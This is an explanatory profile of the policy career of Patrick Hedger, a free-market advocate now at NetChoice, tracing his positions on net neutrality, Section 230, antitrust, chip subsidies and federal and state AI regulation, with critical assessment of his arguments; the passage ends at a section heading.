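# Patrick Hedger's career in free-market policy, from FreedomWorks to NetChoice

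## Education and early posts at FreedomWorks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute

Patrick Hedger is the director of policy at NetChoice, a US trade association of internet companies that opposes most state regulation of artificial intelligence. He came to NetChoice from the free-market movement, a network of US think tanks and advocacy groups that argue for low taxes, limited government and light regulation. Before he took positions on AI, he worked for several years on internet disputes, first about broadband companies and then about large platforms such as Facebook and Google.

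His posts, with the dates that documents support:

- FreedomWorks Foundation: program manager in 2017, director of policy from November 2017 at the latest until at least early 2019
- Competitive Enterprise Institute: research fellow from June 2019 at the latest, gone by 23 September 2020
- Taxpayers Protection Alliance: vice president of policy from 2020, executive director from January 2022
- NetChoice: director of policy, his current post

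The two dates for the Taxpayers Protection Alliance come from a D.C. Bar speaker biography, *Patrick Hedger*, and the Alliance's press release *TPA Announces New Executive Director, Director of Telecom Policy, and Press Secretary* (2022). Hedger's published biographies don't give a start date for FreedomWorks or list a job on Capitol Hill.

Hedger holds a bachelor's degree in government and international politics and a master's in public policy, both from George Mason University in Virginia. According to his NetChoice staff biography, *Patrick Hedger*, he grew up in a small-business household, which inspired him to argue for policies that promote innovation and entrepreneurship. That is his employer's account, but Hedger himself cited his parents' cottage-rental business in a 2020 article as evidence in a dispute over internet law.

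Hedger has worked for different kinds of organisation. A think tank publishes research and commentary and tries to persuade officials with it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute is one, but it lists "Capitol Hill outreach" among its methods alongside studies and op-eds, so its research and lobbying are hard to separate. An advocacy group organises supporters to press politicians directly. FreedomWorks did this through several linked bodies, including a charitable foundation, an issue-activism arm and two political action committees, according to FEE's *Adam Brandon*, a biography of its president. A trade association such as NetChoice gets its money from member companies and represents their shared interests before governments and courts. A think-tank fellow can therefore criticise a large company more freely than a trade association's policy director can criticise a member, and in 2020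 Hedger and two co-authors criticised Amazon.

Much of what he wrote at all of these organisations relies on a distinction between ex ante and ex post regulation. A company must meet an ex ante rule, such as a licensing requirement, before it releases a product. Ex post regulation penalises a company after it causes harm, as a fraud suit does. Free-market groups generally prefer ex post regulation and pair it with permissionless innovation, the principle that the law should allow new technology unless there is a compelling case that it will do serious harm. The policy analyst Adam Thierer told Congress that the choice was whether AI would be "born free" or born in a regulatory cage. The usual objection is that penalties come after the harm and do little good when it is irreversible or the victims cannot prove who caused it.

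### FreedomWorks and the repeal of net neutrality

Net neutrality rules bar internet providers from blocking, slowing or charging extra for particular online traffic. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, tried twice to enforce such rules without classing providers as common carriers, and lost in court to Comcast in 2010 and to Verizon in 2014. Wood (2018), in *Written Testimony of Matthew F. Wood*, gave this history to a House subcommittee on behalf of Free Press, an advocacy group that supports the rules. In 2015 the FCC put providers under Title II of the Communications Act, which governs telephone companies and other common carriers. Ajit Pai, the Republican who became chairman in 2017, proposed reversing this in a plan called "Restoring Internet Freedom".

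Hedger was then a program manager at the FreedomWorks Foundation. The foundation filed three sets of formal comments in support of Pai, one each from Hedger, its chief economist Wayne Brough and former Virginia attorney general Ken Cuccinelli. FreedomWorks also took credit for "over 30,000" comments from its activists. When it endorsed the final draft in late November, it put the figure at "nearly 30,000" and gave Hedger's title as director of policy. FreedomWorks' later statement, *With Light Touch Internet Regulation Innovation Will Once Again Thrive*, reports that activists took more than 350,000 "actions" to press members of Congress, but does not define the term.

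These are all the group's own counts, and they are small compared with the millions of people who, by Wood's account, wrote to the commission against the repeal. The FCC voted 3 to 2 for repeal on 14 December 2017. The Competitive Enterprise Institute calls the campaign successful in its biography of Hedger, but the campaign may have changed very little, because Pai had proposed the repeal before the comments came in and led a Republican majority.

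Hedger's main argument, made in November 2017, was that utility-style regulation of railroads, telephones, electricity and airlines had led to exactly what supporters of net neutrality feared from its absence: less competition, higher prices, stagnant investment and corruption. The foundation argued that such regulation keeps out new competitors and so removes the pressure on existing ones. Wood countered that Title II has applied to mobile phone calls since cellular service began, and that in the early 1990s Congress and the FCC freed the prices of those calls while keeping the duty not to discriminate among them. A regulator can evidently use the non-discrimination part of carrier law without the price controls that did the damage in Hedger's examples. Wood added that many households have only one provider of high-speed service and so cannot switch if it misbehaves, and that providers had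 in the past blocked FaceTime, Skype and rival payment apps.

Hedger's second argument was about who should police internet providers. When the repeal took effect in 2018, he told FreedomWorks that the federal government, through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), would now be limited to acting as "police, not planners", which is the ex post position. The FTC is the general consumer-protection agency and can sue companies for deceiving or unfairly harming customers, but common carriers are exempt by law. Hedger therefore welcomed an appeals court's ruling against AT&T, which had claimed that exemption, because the ruling confirmed that the agency could act against internet providers. The repeal left no specific federal ban on blocking or slowing traffic. A provider that slowed a rival's video service and disclosed it would have broken no promise to its customers.

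In a FreedomWorks statement in early 2019, as House Democrats tried to revive the rules, Hedger said that broadband investment had rebounded, that average internet speeds had risen 40 percent, and that the number of Americans with high-speed connections had grown 20 percent in the year after the repeal. He cited no source for these figures, and the dates don't fit his claim well. The old rules, which he blamed, stayed in force until June 2018, so they covered half of the year after the December 2017 repeal vote, and a full year without them had not yet passed when he spoke.

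Free Press had its own figures, from data that providers report to the FCC. In areas with the newer cable standard, the average speed offered rose 47 percent after the 2015 rules, from 118 to 173 megabits per second. For fibre to the home, it rose 51 percent, from 251 to 380. The share of the population that could buy a wired service faster than 300 megabits more than doubled in eighteen months, from 10.5 to nearly 23 percent. These figures don't prove that the rules helped, since speeds rise with new equipment whatever the law. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that Title II had crippled the networks, and they make a 40 percent rise after the repeal look like a continuation of the earlier trend.

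Hedger also took the silence about net neutrality in the 2018 midterm elections as a sign that voters had recognized that the alarm was unfounded. A University of Maryland poll that Wood cited, taken days before the FCC's vote, found that 83 percent of respondents opposed the repeal, including 75 percent of Republicans. The poll is compatible with the silence in the midterms, since people may dislike a policy without basing their vote on it.

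In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the repeal's new classification but sent three questions back to the commission, on public safety, access to utility poles and a broadband subsidy for poor households. Hedger, by then at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, filed comments for it on the public-safety question, and FreedomWorks endorsed them in its own filing. The court also struck down the order's ban on state net neutrality rules, and California's law survived the industry's challenge. A Democratic majority at the FCC restored the federal rules in April 2024, but another appeals court threw them out in January 2025. Hedger's side had prevailed at the federal level but had not stopped state regulation, which the industry would later face over AI as well.

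### Section 230 and the Republican turn against technology companies

Hedger's next opponents were mostly on his own side. By 2020 many Republicans believed that Facebook, Google and Twitter were suppressing conservative speech, and they wanted to punish them using Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post and for how they moderate it. Brookings' *Trump's Section 230 reform is repudiation in disguise* gives the example that if someone defames you in a Facebook comment, you can sue the commenter but not Facebook. In May 2020 President Trump signed an executive order against the law, and the Commerce Department then petitioned the FCC to narrow it.

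Hedger (2020) answered with *The GOP Section 230 Strategy Will Benefit Trump and Only Trump* in The Bulwark, a centre-right publication critical of Trump. He argued that removing Section 230's liability shield would hurt conservatives themselves. Before 1996, a site that deleted pornography or spam took on liability for everything else its users posted, so many sites moderated nothing or allowed no comments. Without the shield, he reasoned, companies would face that choice again. If they stopped moderating, their sites would fill with violent and pornographic material, most of it lawful. If they moderated more strictly, the work would fall to the same moderators whom Republicans accuse of bias. The change would also help two groups that conservatives had long regarded as adversaries. Trial lawyers would profit from the lawsuits, and newspapers and broadcasters would win back advertising from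 their online rivals.

Hedger then argued that repealing Section 230 would protect incumbents like Facebook, which can pay for large numbers of moderators, from small start-ups that can't. The law also covers online marketplaces. Hedger's parents supported their retirement by renting out a cottage through Airbnb and HomeAway, and he wrote that without Section 230 they would be putting "For Rent" signs in the yard.

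He conceded that the companies might apply their terms unevenly. The weaker part of the article is its certainty about what would disappear without Section 230. He wrote that YouTube would not exist, but it has long operated in Europe, where a host loses its protection if it knows of an illegal post and leaves it up. He did not discuss regimes between the American law and no law at all.

Eight weeks later, Hedger (2020) connected the issue to his old campaign in *Taking Up Trump's Sec. 230 Petition Would Be a Mistake*, telling the FCC's Republicans that they were about to throw away their best achievement. Republicans had objected when the Obama White House pressured an independent commission over net neutrality, and now their own White House was doing the same. The arguments were also similar. Progressives had wanted internet providers treated as utilities because a few large ones could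 block or favour traffic, and conservatives had replied that these were private companies with property rights. Now conservatives wanted large platforms treated as "public squares" because a few of them could delete or favour posts. He thought his party could not win the next round of the debate from the position that "Facebook is a public square but Comcast is not a public utility."

Hedger's charge of inconsistency applies to anyone who wants to leave Comcast unregulated but regulate Facebook, not to those who want the reverse. In testimony, Wood distinguished companies that transmit information from websites that supply it. Under that distinction, one can consistently forbid carriers to discriminate while leaving websites their editorial freedom. Hedger knew that lawyers would draw such distinctions, but he called this hair-splitting that would not matter "in the court of public opinion".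 He was arguing about what a party can defend to voters and mostly left the legal question alone. Pai said in October 2020 that the commission would take up the petition, but he dropped it after Trump lost the election. President Biden revoked the order in 2021.

In September 2020 the Competitive Enterprise Institute made the same case at greater length in *Terrible Tech 2.0*, a catalogue of bills it wanted Congress to reject. The institute credited its release to six people, including Hedger, so no single passage can be safely attributed to him. *Terrible Tech 2.0* criticized a bipartisan urge to control the internet and "the algorithms and artificial intelligence" behind it, and proposed a "separation of technology and state" instead.

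A bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have removed the largest platforms' immunity unless they proved to the FTC every two years that they moderated without political bias. The six replied that nobody can prove the absence of bias, and that a future commission would not share Hawley's idea of neutrality. A second Hawley bill applied only to platforms above a size threshold, such as 30 million US users, which would push a growing rival to sell itself to a much larger company that already had the compliance staff.

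They also complained of a "patchwork", the industry's word for differing laws in the 50 states. They gave one federal privacy bill some credit because it would override state laws and spare companies a "compliance nightmare", and they called for federal law to override state law on telecommunications equipment as well. Two weeks later, Hedger and two of the same colleagues objected to a federal law against price gouging, partly because it would impose a standard on more than a dozen states that did not want one. In each case, they favored whichever level of government would regulate less.

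### The case against antitrust action

By 25 June 2019, Hedger was writing for the institute about antitrust, the law against monopolies and against mergers or conduct that harm competition. Tim Cook of Apple and Nick Clegg of Facebook had been criticising each other's business models in public. In *If Facebook and Apple are Feuding, How Are they Monopolies?*, Hedger argued that companies do not spend effort attacking firms they do not compete with, adding that nobody has ever seen Coca-Cola quarrel with Goodyear. His argument proves less than he wanted, because two firms can compete for users' trust and advertisers' money while each dominates a market of its own, and courts look at the market where the alleged abuse took place.

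Much therefore depends on how one defines the market. *Terrible Tech 2.0* noted that Amazon had about half of online retail but only about 5 percent of all retail, and said that none of the cases against Google, Amazon and Facebook had merit. *Antitrust’s High-Tech Exceptionalism*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, takes the opposite view. It says that each of the four largest firms controls a segment of the market, and it blames courts for exempting them from ordinary rules.

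During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Competitive Enterprise Institute ran a project called #NeverNeeded, which listed regulations it wanted suspended during the emergency and then abolished. Hedger was one of five contributors to the institute's *Repeal #NeverNeeded Regulations Hindering Use of Tech at Home During Deadly Pandemic*, whose proposals included suspending internet sales taxes. He then wrote *Repeal #NeverNeeded Antitrust Laws that Hinder COVID-19 Response* with Jessica Melugin and Ryan Young, published by the institute on 23 September 2020. When Young announced it in the institute's *New Paper*, he already called Hedger a "former colleague".

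The three wanted federal and state investigations of the technology firms suspended during the crisis and "ideally, abandoned permanently". Their first reason was the burden on the companies. Google had handed over more than 100,000 pages to a group of 48 states, and a company under investigation may hold back a useful product for fear of the regulator. On this view, the main harm of antitrust is the innovation it prevents, which nobody can measure.

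They then defended mergers. Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, when it had 13 employees and about 30 million users, and turned it into a service with over a billion users. Their account of Facebook's motives relied on former Facebook employees who had spoken to CNBC. T-Mobile, with 80 million subscribers, and Sprint, with 50 million, could together challenge AT&T and Verizon, which had around 150 million each. They also argued that the hope of a buyout draws founders and investors into a market, citing a 2004 study which found that new banks were more likely to enter markets where mergers had taken place. Banking differs from social networks, where each new user makes the largest service more attractive.

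They argued that the test under American antitrust law is whether consumers are worse off. Many of these services are free and keep improving, so the three found it "hard to imagine" that the investigations would find any harm. A free service can still harm its users through weaker privacy or lower quality, but they treated those concerns as attempts to stretch the law. In *Can COVID-19 Get Congress to Finally Strengthen U.S. Antitrust Law?*, Lande and Vaheesan drew the opposite lesson from the pandemic, arguing that mergers had left the economy less resilient and weakened the response to the virus.

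Hedger and his co-authors were willing to criticize the companies too. Amazon had asked Congress for a federal law against price gouging, and they accused it of trying to raise its rivals' costs and get out of antitrust trouble.

Against their advice, the Justice Department sued Google on 20 October 2020, less than a month after the paper appeared, and the FTC sued Facebook that December. The prediction has had mixed results in court. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in April 2025 a second judge ruled against its advertising business. In November 2025 another judge rejected the FTC's case over Instagram and WhatsApp, finding that Facebook's parent company, Meta, faced real competition from TikTok and YouTube. That reasoning is close to Hedger's own on how broadly to define the market.

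## The Taxpayers Protection Alliance and Hedger's first positions on AI

While the cases against Google and Facebook moved through the courts, Hedger was working to keep Congress from passing a stricter antitrust law. He was then at the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a Washington advocacy group founded in 2011 that campaigns for lower taxes and less public spending. He joined in 2020 as vice president of policy, and in January 2022 the group promoted him to executive director under its president, David Williams. He began treating AI as a separate subject only in late 2023. By then he had spent two years opposing new rules for the largest technology companies, and he applied much of the same reasoning to AI.

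### Who pays for the Alliance

The Alliance calls itself non-partisan and says it educates the public about the government's effects on the economy. InfluenceWatch's profile, *Taxpayers Protection Alliance (TPA)*, calls it "right-of-center" and lists campaigns against solar subsidies, drug price controls and a larger tax agency. The Alliance is a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation under US tax law, so it may lobby and need not publish its donors' names. Most public information about its funding comes from the tax filings of other non-profits, which must list the grants they make.

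Sludge (2018), an investigative news site, used such filings to show that two trade associations had funded the Alliance continuously for several years: NCTA, which represents cable companies, and CTIA, which represents wireless companies. These are the industries whose side Hedger took over net neutrality, and they were paying the group before he arrived. InfluenceWatch and a grants database, Cause IQ's *The Taxpayers Protection Alliance*, record further contributions:

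- PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' association: $65,000 in 2019 and $60,000 in 2020
- NetChoice, Hedger's later employer: $40,000, year not given
- NCTA: $30,000, year not given
- Alliance on Antitrust, a non-profit that opposes regulation of the technology industry and gets money from Google and other technology firms: amount not given

The known sums are all far below the group's income in its busiest year. ProPublica's *Taxpayers Protection Alliance*, a collection of the group's tax filings, shows revenue of $2.3 million in the year to February 2022, $32.3 million the next year and $1.6 million the year after. The peak coincides with a large advertising campaign against antitrust bills, so the money may well have been given for that purpose, but the filings don't list the donors.

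Hedger had argued against the antitrust cases in 2019 and 2020, before he joined the Alliance, so the money is too simple an explanation for his views. His employer at that time, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, had technology donors too. Gizmodo's June 2021 article *Here’s Who Funds the Tech Think Tanks Asking Congress to Reconsider This* reports that the institute had disclosed donations from Facebook and Google.

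### The 2022 campaign against the antitrust bills

A letter from 13 groups, including the Alliance, NetChoice and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, prompted the Gizmodo article. The letter asked a House committee to reject two bills. One of them, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products over those of businesses that depend on the platforms.

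Three days after announcing Hedger's promotion, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2022) bought digital advertisements aimed at 17 Republican senators, including Chuck Grassley, who had introduced the Senate version of the bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Hedger said that the legislation would destroy American jobs and allow "Chinese tech companies to pull ahead". His 2020 papers had focused mainly on consumers and innovation, so the emphasis on national security was new. In March, the group made a seven-figure ad purchase featuring Keith Kellogg, a retired general. According to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *TPA Launches New Ad Featuring Former National Security Advisor* (2022), Hedger said that this bill and another on app stores would expose Americans to cyberattacks from China and Russia.

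The Alliance's own polling only partly supported the campaign. The Tech Oversight Project's *Google-backed Taxpayers Protection Alliance Releases Poll Showing Support for Antitrust Legislation* (2022), a press release from an opposing group, quotes Politico's account of the poll. Only 1 percent of voters named regulating technology companies as a priority, the result the Alliance wanted. But after the pollster described the bills to the 3,900 respondents, 68 percent approved of them and 19 percent opposed them.

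The largest spending came in late May, after Klobuchar circulated a new draft. In *Internet Regulation*, an analysis for the ad-tracking firm AdImpact, Walsh counted $43.8 million in new advertising against the bill. The Alliance placed $11 million of that, about twelve times as much as NetChoice. The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate and lapsed in January 2023. It is hard to tell how much the Alliance contributed to that outcome, because Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since 2021 (Fortune, 2022).

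### Against subsidies for chipmakers

In July 2022 Hedger opposed the CHIPS Act, which part of the technology industry badly wanted. It offered semiconductor manufacturers $76 billion in grants and tax credits to build factories in the United States. In *Don't Give U.S. Chipmakers a $76 Billion Government Handout*, written for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, he argued that subsidies would make chipmakers dependent on the state and copy China's weakness, the blurred line between government and market. He wrote that American firms already held nearly half of the world market and that Korean and Taiwanese companies were building US plants without needing the money.

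The market-share figure covers all chips, whereas the law's supporters worried most about advanced processors, which came almost entirely from Taiwan. Foreign companies did take the money, including Taiwan's TSMC, which later accepted an award of up to $6.6 billion. President Trump came to hold something like Hedger's view of the law. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, quotes him calling it a "horrible, horrible thing" in March 2025.

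The article shows that Hedger was willing to oppose public money for technology companies as well as regulation of them, although no chipmaker appears among the Alliance's known donors. In January of that year he cited the threat from China as a reason to reject antitrust bills, but in July he dismissed the same threat when others cited it as a reason for government spending.

### The 2023 statement on President Biden's AI order

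President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its most contested part relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Companies training a model that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health had to notify the government and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

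In a response that the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2023) published on 3 November, Hedger said the order "appears to be a stunning expansion of federal authority" over AI. He worried that overregulation would hold back American innovation. He also objected to the use of the Defense Production Act, calling national security a "guise" and a "crutch" for the administration's other priorities. He said Congress should legislate on AI with an approach based on "facts, not fear", instead of waiting for the White House to act.

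"Stunning" is a strong word for this provision, which required companies to report to the government but not to get permission before releasing anything. His point about Congress has held up better, because the order rested on presidential authority alone and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Hedger had also been consistent about process. In 2020 he told the FCC that a Republican White House should not pressure it over Section 230. But he didn't say what Congress should enact.

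Below his statement, the Alliance printed an unsigned list of questions about the order. The list goes further than Hedger did and should not be attributed to him. In it, the Alliance predicted that turning the industry's voluntary safety tests into formal government reviews would "entrench the market shares of large incumbent firms", which can afford the paperwork. The order told NIST, the federal standards agency, to write guidelines for such tests, which falls short of requiring a review. The Alliance also argued that existing agencies can already police AI. It quoted FTC chair Lina Khan in support, though it had accused her a few paragraphs earlier of prosecuting big businesses arbitrarily.

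On 10 January 2024, the Alliance released a policy brief for lawmakers, "Getting Smart About AI". The announcement, Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *TPA Releases Policy Brief Regarding Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), names no author and quotes only Williams, who wanted Congress to see how far existing powers reach before creating new ones. Hedger ran the organisation, but it had had a separate director of technology policy, Dan Savickas, since 2022, so the brief shows the Alliance's position but doesn't establish that Hedger wrote it. The Alliance has held much the same position since he left. In Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *TPA Urges National AI Standard Without Red Tape* (2026), it backed a single national standard for AI but rejected a Republican senator's 291-page draft of one as too burdensome.

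### The Reason article: does AI weaken large firms or entrench them?

Hedger set out his own case at length in a June 2024 Reason article, titled *Will Antitrust Policy Smother the Power of AI?* online and *Antitrust May Smother the Power of AI* in print (Hedger, 2024). He began with a complaint about his own side. Conservatives had resisted antitrust for decades, but distrust of the big platforms' politics had led Republican senators to praise some of the most progressive officials in the Biden administration.

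Hedger argues that AI makes it cheaper to build a product that competes with a large platform, so the technology itself may bring about the competition that antitrust officials are trying to force. Stucke and Ezrachi, who favour intervention, accept part of this argument. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains* (2025), they grant that AI models speed up software development and let new companies enter markets they could not have entered before. They also mention the French start-up Mistral, which said it had trained a model for about $22 million that performed similarly to rivals costing $50 million or more.

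They object that cheap software does not give a newcomer the inputs that AI requires. By their figures, Nvidia sold about 80 percent of the specialised chips in 2024, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about two thirds of the market for rented computing in 2021. The largest technology companies spent over $100 billion on capital improvements in the first half of 2024, mostly for AI. Data is another such input, and Christian Peukert argues in ProMarket that unless newspapers and online forums license their content on standard terms, only the largest AI firms will be able to get that content.

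Distribution is harder still for a small firm. Google and Microsoft can put their own models into search engines and operating systems that people already use. A start-up that builds on one of those models sends its data to the model's owner, often under terms that forbid using the output to train a competing model. Stucke and Ezrachi expect something like today's app stores, with plenty of apps but none that can threaten the store. Under such terms, a new language-learning app could take customers from Duolingo, but its success would also strengthen the model it runs on.

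Hedger's claim therefore holds better for applications than for the models they run on. Even so, Kazimirov, who also favours antitrust action, writes that new model developers "unleashed fierce competition" and threatened the incumbents' lead. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the strongest developers, began as start-ups, but OpenAI took billions of dollars from Microsoft, and Anthropic took billions from Amazon and Google. All three investors also rent out the computing power that developers need.

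Hedger next argued that ex ante rules favour firms that can afford to comply, much as he had said of repealing Section 230. This is a serious objection to rules that cover every developer, but it is much weaker against rules that cover only the largest companies. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, the second House bill that the Alliance opposed in 2021, applied only to platforms with at least 50 million monthly US users and a market value of at least $600 billion, so no start-up would have had to comply. Stucke and Ezrachi want some ex ante regulation of AI because lawsuits take years and keeping a market open is easier than reopening it, though they accept that lawmakers must weigh the total burden on companies.

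In the last part of the article, Hedger argued, as he had in his 2020 defence of buyouts, that antitrust cases and limits on mergers reduce investment and remove the buyers that start-up investors count on. Venture funds expect most of their companies to fail, and they earn their returns from the few that list on a stock exchange or sell to a larger firm.

Nearly a third of venture capital investments in 2024 went to AI companies, according to Stucke and Ezrachi, while the government was suing Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple. Investment might have been higher without the lawsuits, but these figures show no shortage of it in AI.

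Buyers also stayed in the market but changed the form of their deals. In March 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection $650 million and hired its key staff, including two founders, without buying the company. In *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, a 2026 comment in the University of Chicago Law Review, Fridman calls such deals "reverse acquihires" and argues that they should go through merger review like any other purchase of assets. Hedger could reply that companies use these arrangements only because ordinary purchases have become so risky. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, agrees that fear of review drives these deals, but it disputes the industry's view that selling to a large firm is a harmless "natural exit route", since the buyer may want to remove a future competitor.

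Blocking a merger can also keep a supplier available to other companies. The Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem* cites Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm. Nvidia abandoned the purchase after the FTC sued. Arm stayed independent, and Google now uses its technology in processors that compete with Nvidia's. Google had begun designing AI chips years before Nvidia's bid, so Arm's independence only partly explains those processors.

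Hedger's appeal to fellow conservatives did not settle the matter among them either. Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, and co-author Frazier warn that passive regulators risk letting AI repeat the history of social media, where a few giants bought up their young competitors.

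## Director of policy at NetChoice and the case against state AI laws

NetChoice hired Hedger in the autumn of 2024. Axios' *Tech Policy* (2024) reported on 1 November that he would be its director of policy. In NetChoice's undated announcement, its president, Steve DelBianco, called him "a policy stalwart for free market principles". He still holds the post. He signed a comment to the FTC under that title on 31 July 2026, and NetChoice's *About Us* lists him on its staff. His staff biography lists his fields as antitrust, content moderation and free speech, data privacy and economic policy. It does not mention AI, although he has signed NetChoice's comments on AI to two federal bodies.

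### What NetChoice does

NetChoice was founded in 2001. *Declaration of Bartlett Cleland* (2024), a sworn statement by the general counsel NetChoice hired alongside Hedger, lists its members as of November 2024. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Netflix, PayPal, Pinterest, Snap, Waymo and X, as well as Airbnb and HomeAway, which Hedger's parents used to rent out their cottage. AI developers have joined since. Hedger's 2026 comment describes xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as a member, and Biometric Update's *NetChoice keeps suing, states keep legislating in age check tug of war* names OpenAI among the companies for which NetChoice fights age-check laws.

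Most trade associations lobby and leave lawsuits to their members, but NetChoice brings its own. Pluribus News calls it the technology industry's "litigator-in-chief" and reports that it had $34 million in revenue in 2022 with only nine full-time staff. In 2023 it set up a Litigation Center, which it says has since grown to 25 active cases. Many of its suits challenge state laws on social media and children. On 13 November 2026, it sued New York over a law that would make websites display warnings written by the state (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

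Hedger works on the side of NetChoice that tries to influence rules before they are made. Cleland describes that work as testimony, comments on proposed regulations, position papers and meetings with officials, and says that NetChoice sets its policy agenda with its board and members. Hedger's comments carry a note that they do not necessarily represent the members' views, but they are official positions of NetChoice, and outsiders cannot tell which parts reflect his own views.

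### The March 2025 comment to the White House

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what the Trump administration should put in its AI Action Plan. Hedger (2025), in *Comment for the Record*, answered on 14 March that China had nearly caught up with the United States, but that America did not need "a radical new approach" to stay ahead and should keep to two principles. The first was permissionless innovation, which he took from a 2016 paper by Adam Thierer and Michael Wilt. The second was "regulatory humility", which meant that regulators should not try to foresee every misuse of a technology and should respond to problems that appear with narrow rules for the sector concerned. If today's car regulations had applied to the Ford Model T, he wrote, the car industry as we know it would probably not exist.

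He then asked the administration to take three actions immediately and to support three others. Most of the six requests had produced mixed results or none by the time he wrote to OSTP again in October 2025.

| Request | What happened |
|---|---|
| Replace President Biden's order on building data centres on federal land, which set wage and clean-energy conditions | Trump revoked it in July 2025 and ordered faster permits |
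| Settle the antitrust cases against large AI investors | The government pressed on with many of them, but judges refused the harshest remedies against Google and rejected the case against Meta |
| Undo Biden-era changes to merger review | By October 2025 officials had restored early clearance for simple mergers but kept the longer filing form and stricter guidelines |
| Pass a national privacy law that overrides state laws | Congress had not done so by October 2025, when Hedger asked again |
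| Let companies deduct investment and research costs at once | Congress restored both deductions in July 2025 |
| Rely on existing law | In a July 2026 draft, the FTC affirmed that its powers over deception cover AI |

The successes are weak evidence of Hedger's influence. OSTP received more than 10,000 comments, many of them from companies that wanted the same things, and Republicans had been trying to renew the investment deduction since it began to shrink in 2023. He also asked Congress to restore the research tax credit, which Congress had made permanent in 2015 and was still in force. In 2022, companies had lost a different tax break, the right to deduct research spending in the year they spent the money.

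The antitrust request mattered a great deal to NetChoice's largest members. Hedger's example was a Justice Department proposal that would have made Google give up its $3 billion investment in Anthropic. He acknowledged that the department had dropped that demand a week before he wrote, but he objected to the rest of the proposal because it would have limited Google's ability to build AI into its other products. His reasoning is hard to reconcile with his 2024 Reason article, which argued that AI makes it cheaper to challenge the large platforms. Now he wrote that early AI had depended on capital, data and knowledge that "only the major technology companies can provide". Stucke and Ezrachi argue for intervention from a similar premise.

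In September 2025 Amit Mehta, the judge in the Google search case, gave the earlier argument some support when he refused to break the company up, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with search. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that another judge rejected a breakup of Google's advertising business a year later. The companies got this relief from the courts rather than through the settlements Hedger had asked for.

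His sixth request was the most general. He called the idea of AI as an unregulated "wild west" a fiction and listed the laws that already apply: health privacy rules, credit and fair-housing law, civil rights law, the FTC's powers over deception, and defamation suits over deepfakes. The list is accurate, but nearly all of these laws govern what someone does with an AI system in a particular setting, such as refusing a loan. They do much less to govern how a developer should test a general-purpose model before anyone has used it. He also wrote that AI can detect deepfake audio 99 percent of the time. The figure is a claim by Pindrop, a company that sells such detection. Hedger did not mention that Pindrop was on NetChoice's member list four months earlier.

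### The October 2025 comment

The Action Plan came out in July 2025. In a statement published by NetChoice, Hedger said the difference from the Biden administration was "effectively night and day", and that the European Union's habit of regulating had left it without "a serious tech sector of any kind". That is an exaggeration, since the EU is home to ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce every advanced chip.

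OSTP then asked which federal rules still hindered AI. In a second *Comment for the Record* (2025), dated 27 October, Hedger repeated the requests on antitrust, mergers and privacy and added a list of Biden-era documents. Nobody enforced these documents, but he argued that states and foreign governments might copy them and a future president might revive them.

He began with the voluntary commitments on AI safety that the Biden White House had obtained from companies in 2023. He argued that the government has so much leverage over technology companies that such promises are hardly voluntary, and that a phrase like "societal risks" is too vague to follow. He conceded that many of the ideas were sound and asked the administration to rewrite the commitments with the industry. Amazon, Google and Meta had signed the first set. Hedger did not discuss its promise to test models before release for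 dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Hedger made a more original argument about the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from NIST. He pointed out that state laws refer to the guide. Colorado's AI law, for instance, gave companies that followed it a defence against enforcement. Changing the federal guide could therefore make state laws more alike without a vote in Congress. The Action Plan had already called for a revision that would remove the guide's references to diversity, misinformation and climate change.

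One of Hedger's examples was wrong. To show how states use the framework, he quoted an article by the law firm Baker McKenzie, published on 11 September 2024, which said California's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047) required developers to consider NIST's guidance. The legislature had passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it eighteen days after the article appeared. Hedger quoted the passage a year later without a correction. His point still holds, though he did not mention the law that supports it. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that makes large developers publish how they take national standards into account.

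He then listed more than two dozen documents and tasks from Biden's 2023 order that he thought the administration should review and perhaps rescind. They include guidelines for red-team tests, guidance on measuring what models can do, and guidelines on "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful models that could seriously threaten security or public health. He argued in detail against only one document, the Labor Department's principles on AI and workers, which he thought were vague and mostly repeated existing law. He gave no separate reasons for including the safety items.

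Finally, he asked for a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, which had restricted exports of AI chips and of model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. The Commerce Department had announced in May that it would rescind the rule but had not formally done so. Hedger wanted American companies to expand abroad quickly, partly because more users produce more data, which improves the product and attracts still more users. He called this cycle "very difficult for smaller, local competitors to match". Critics of the large platforms describe the same cycle when they argue for antitrust action in the United States.

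### The patchwork argument and the moratorium

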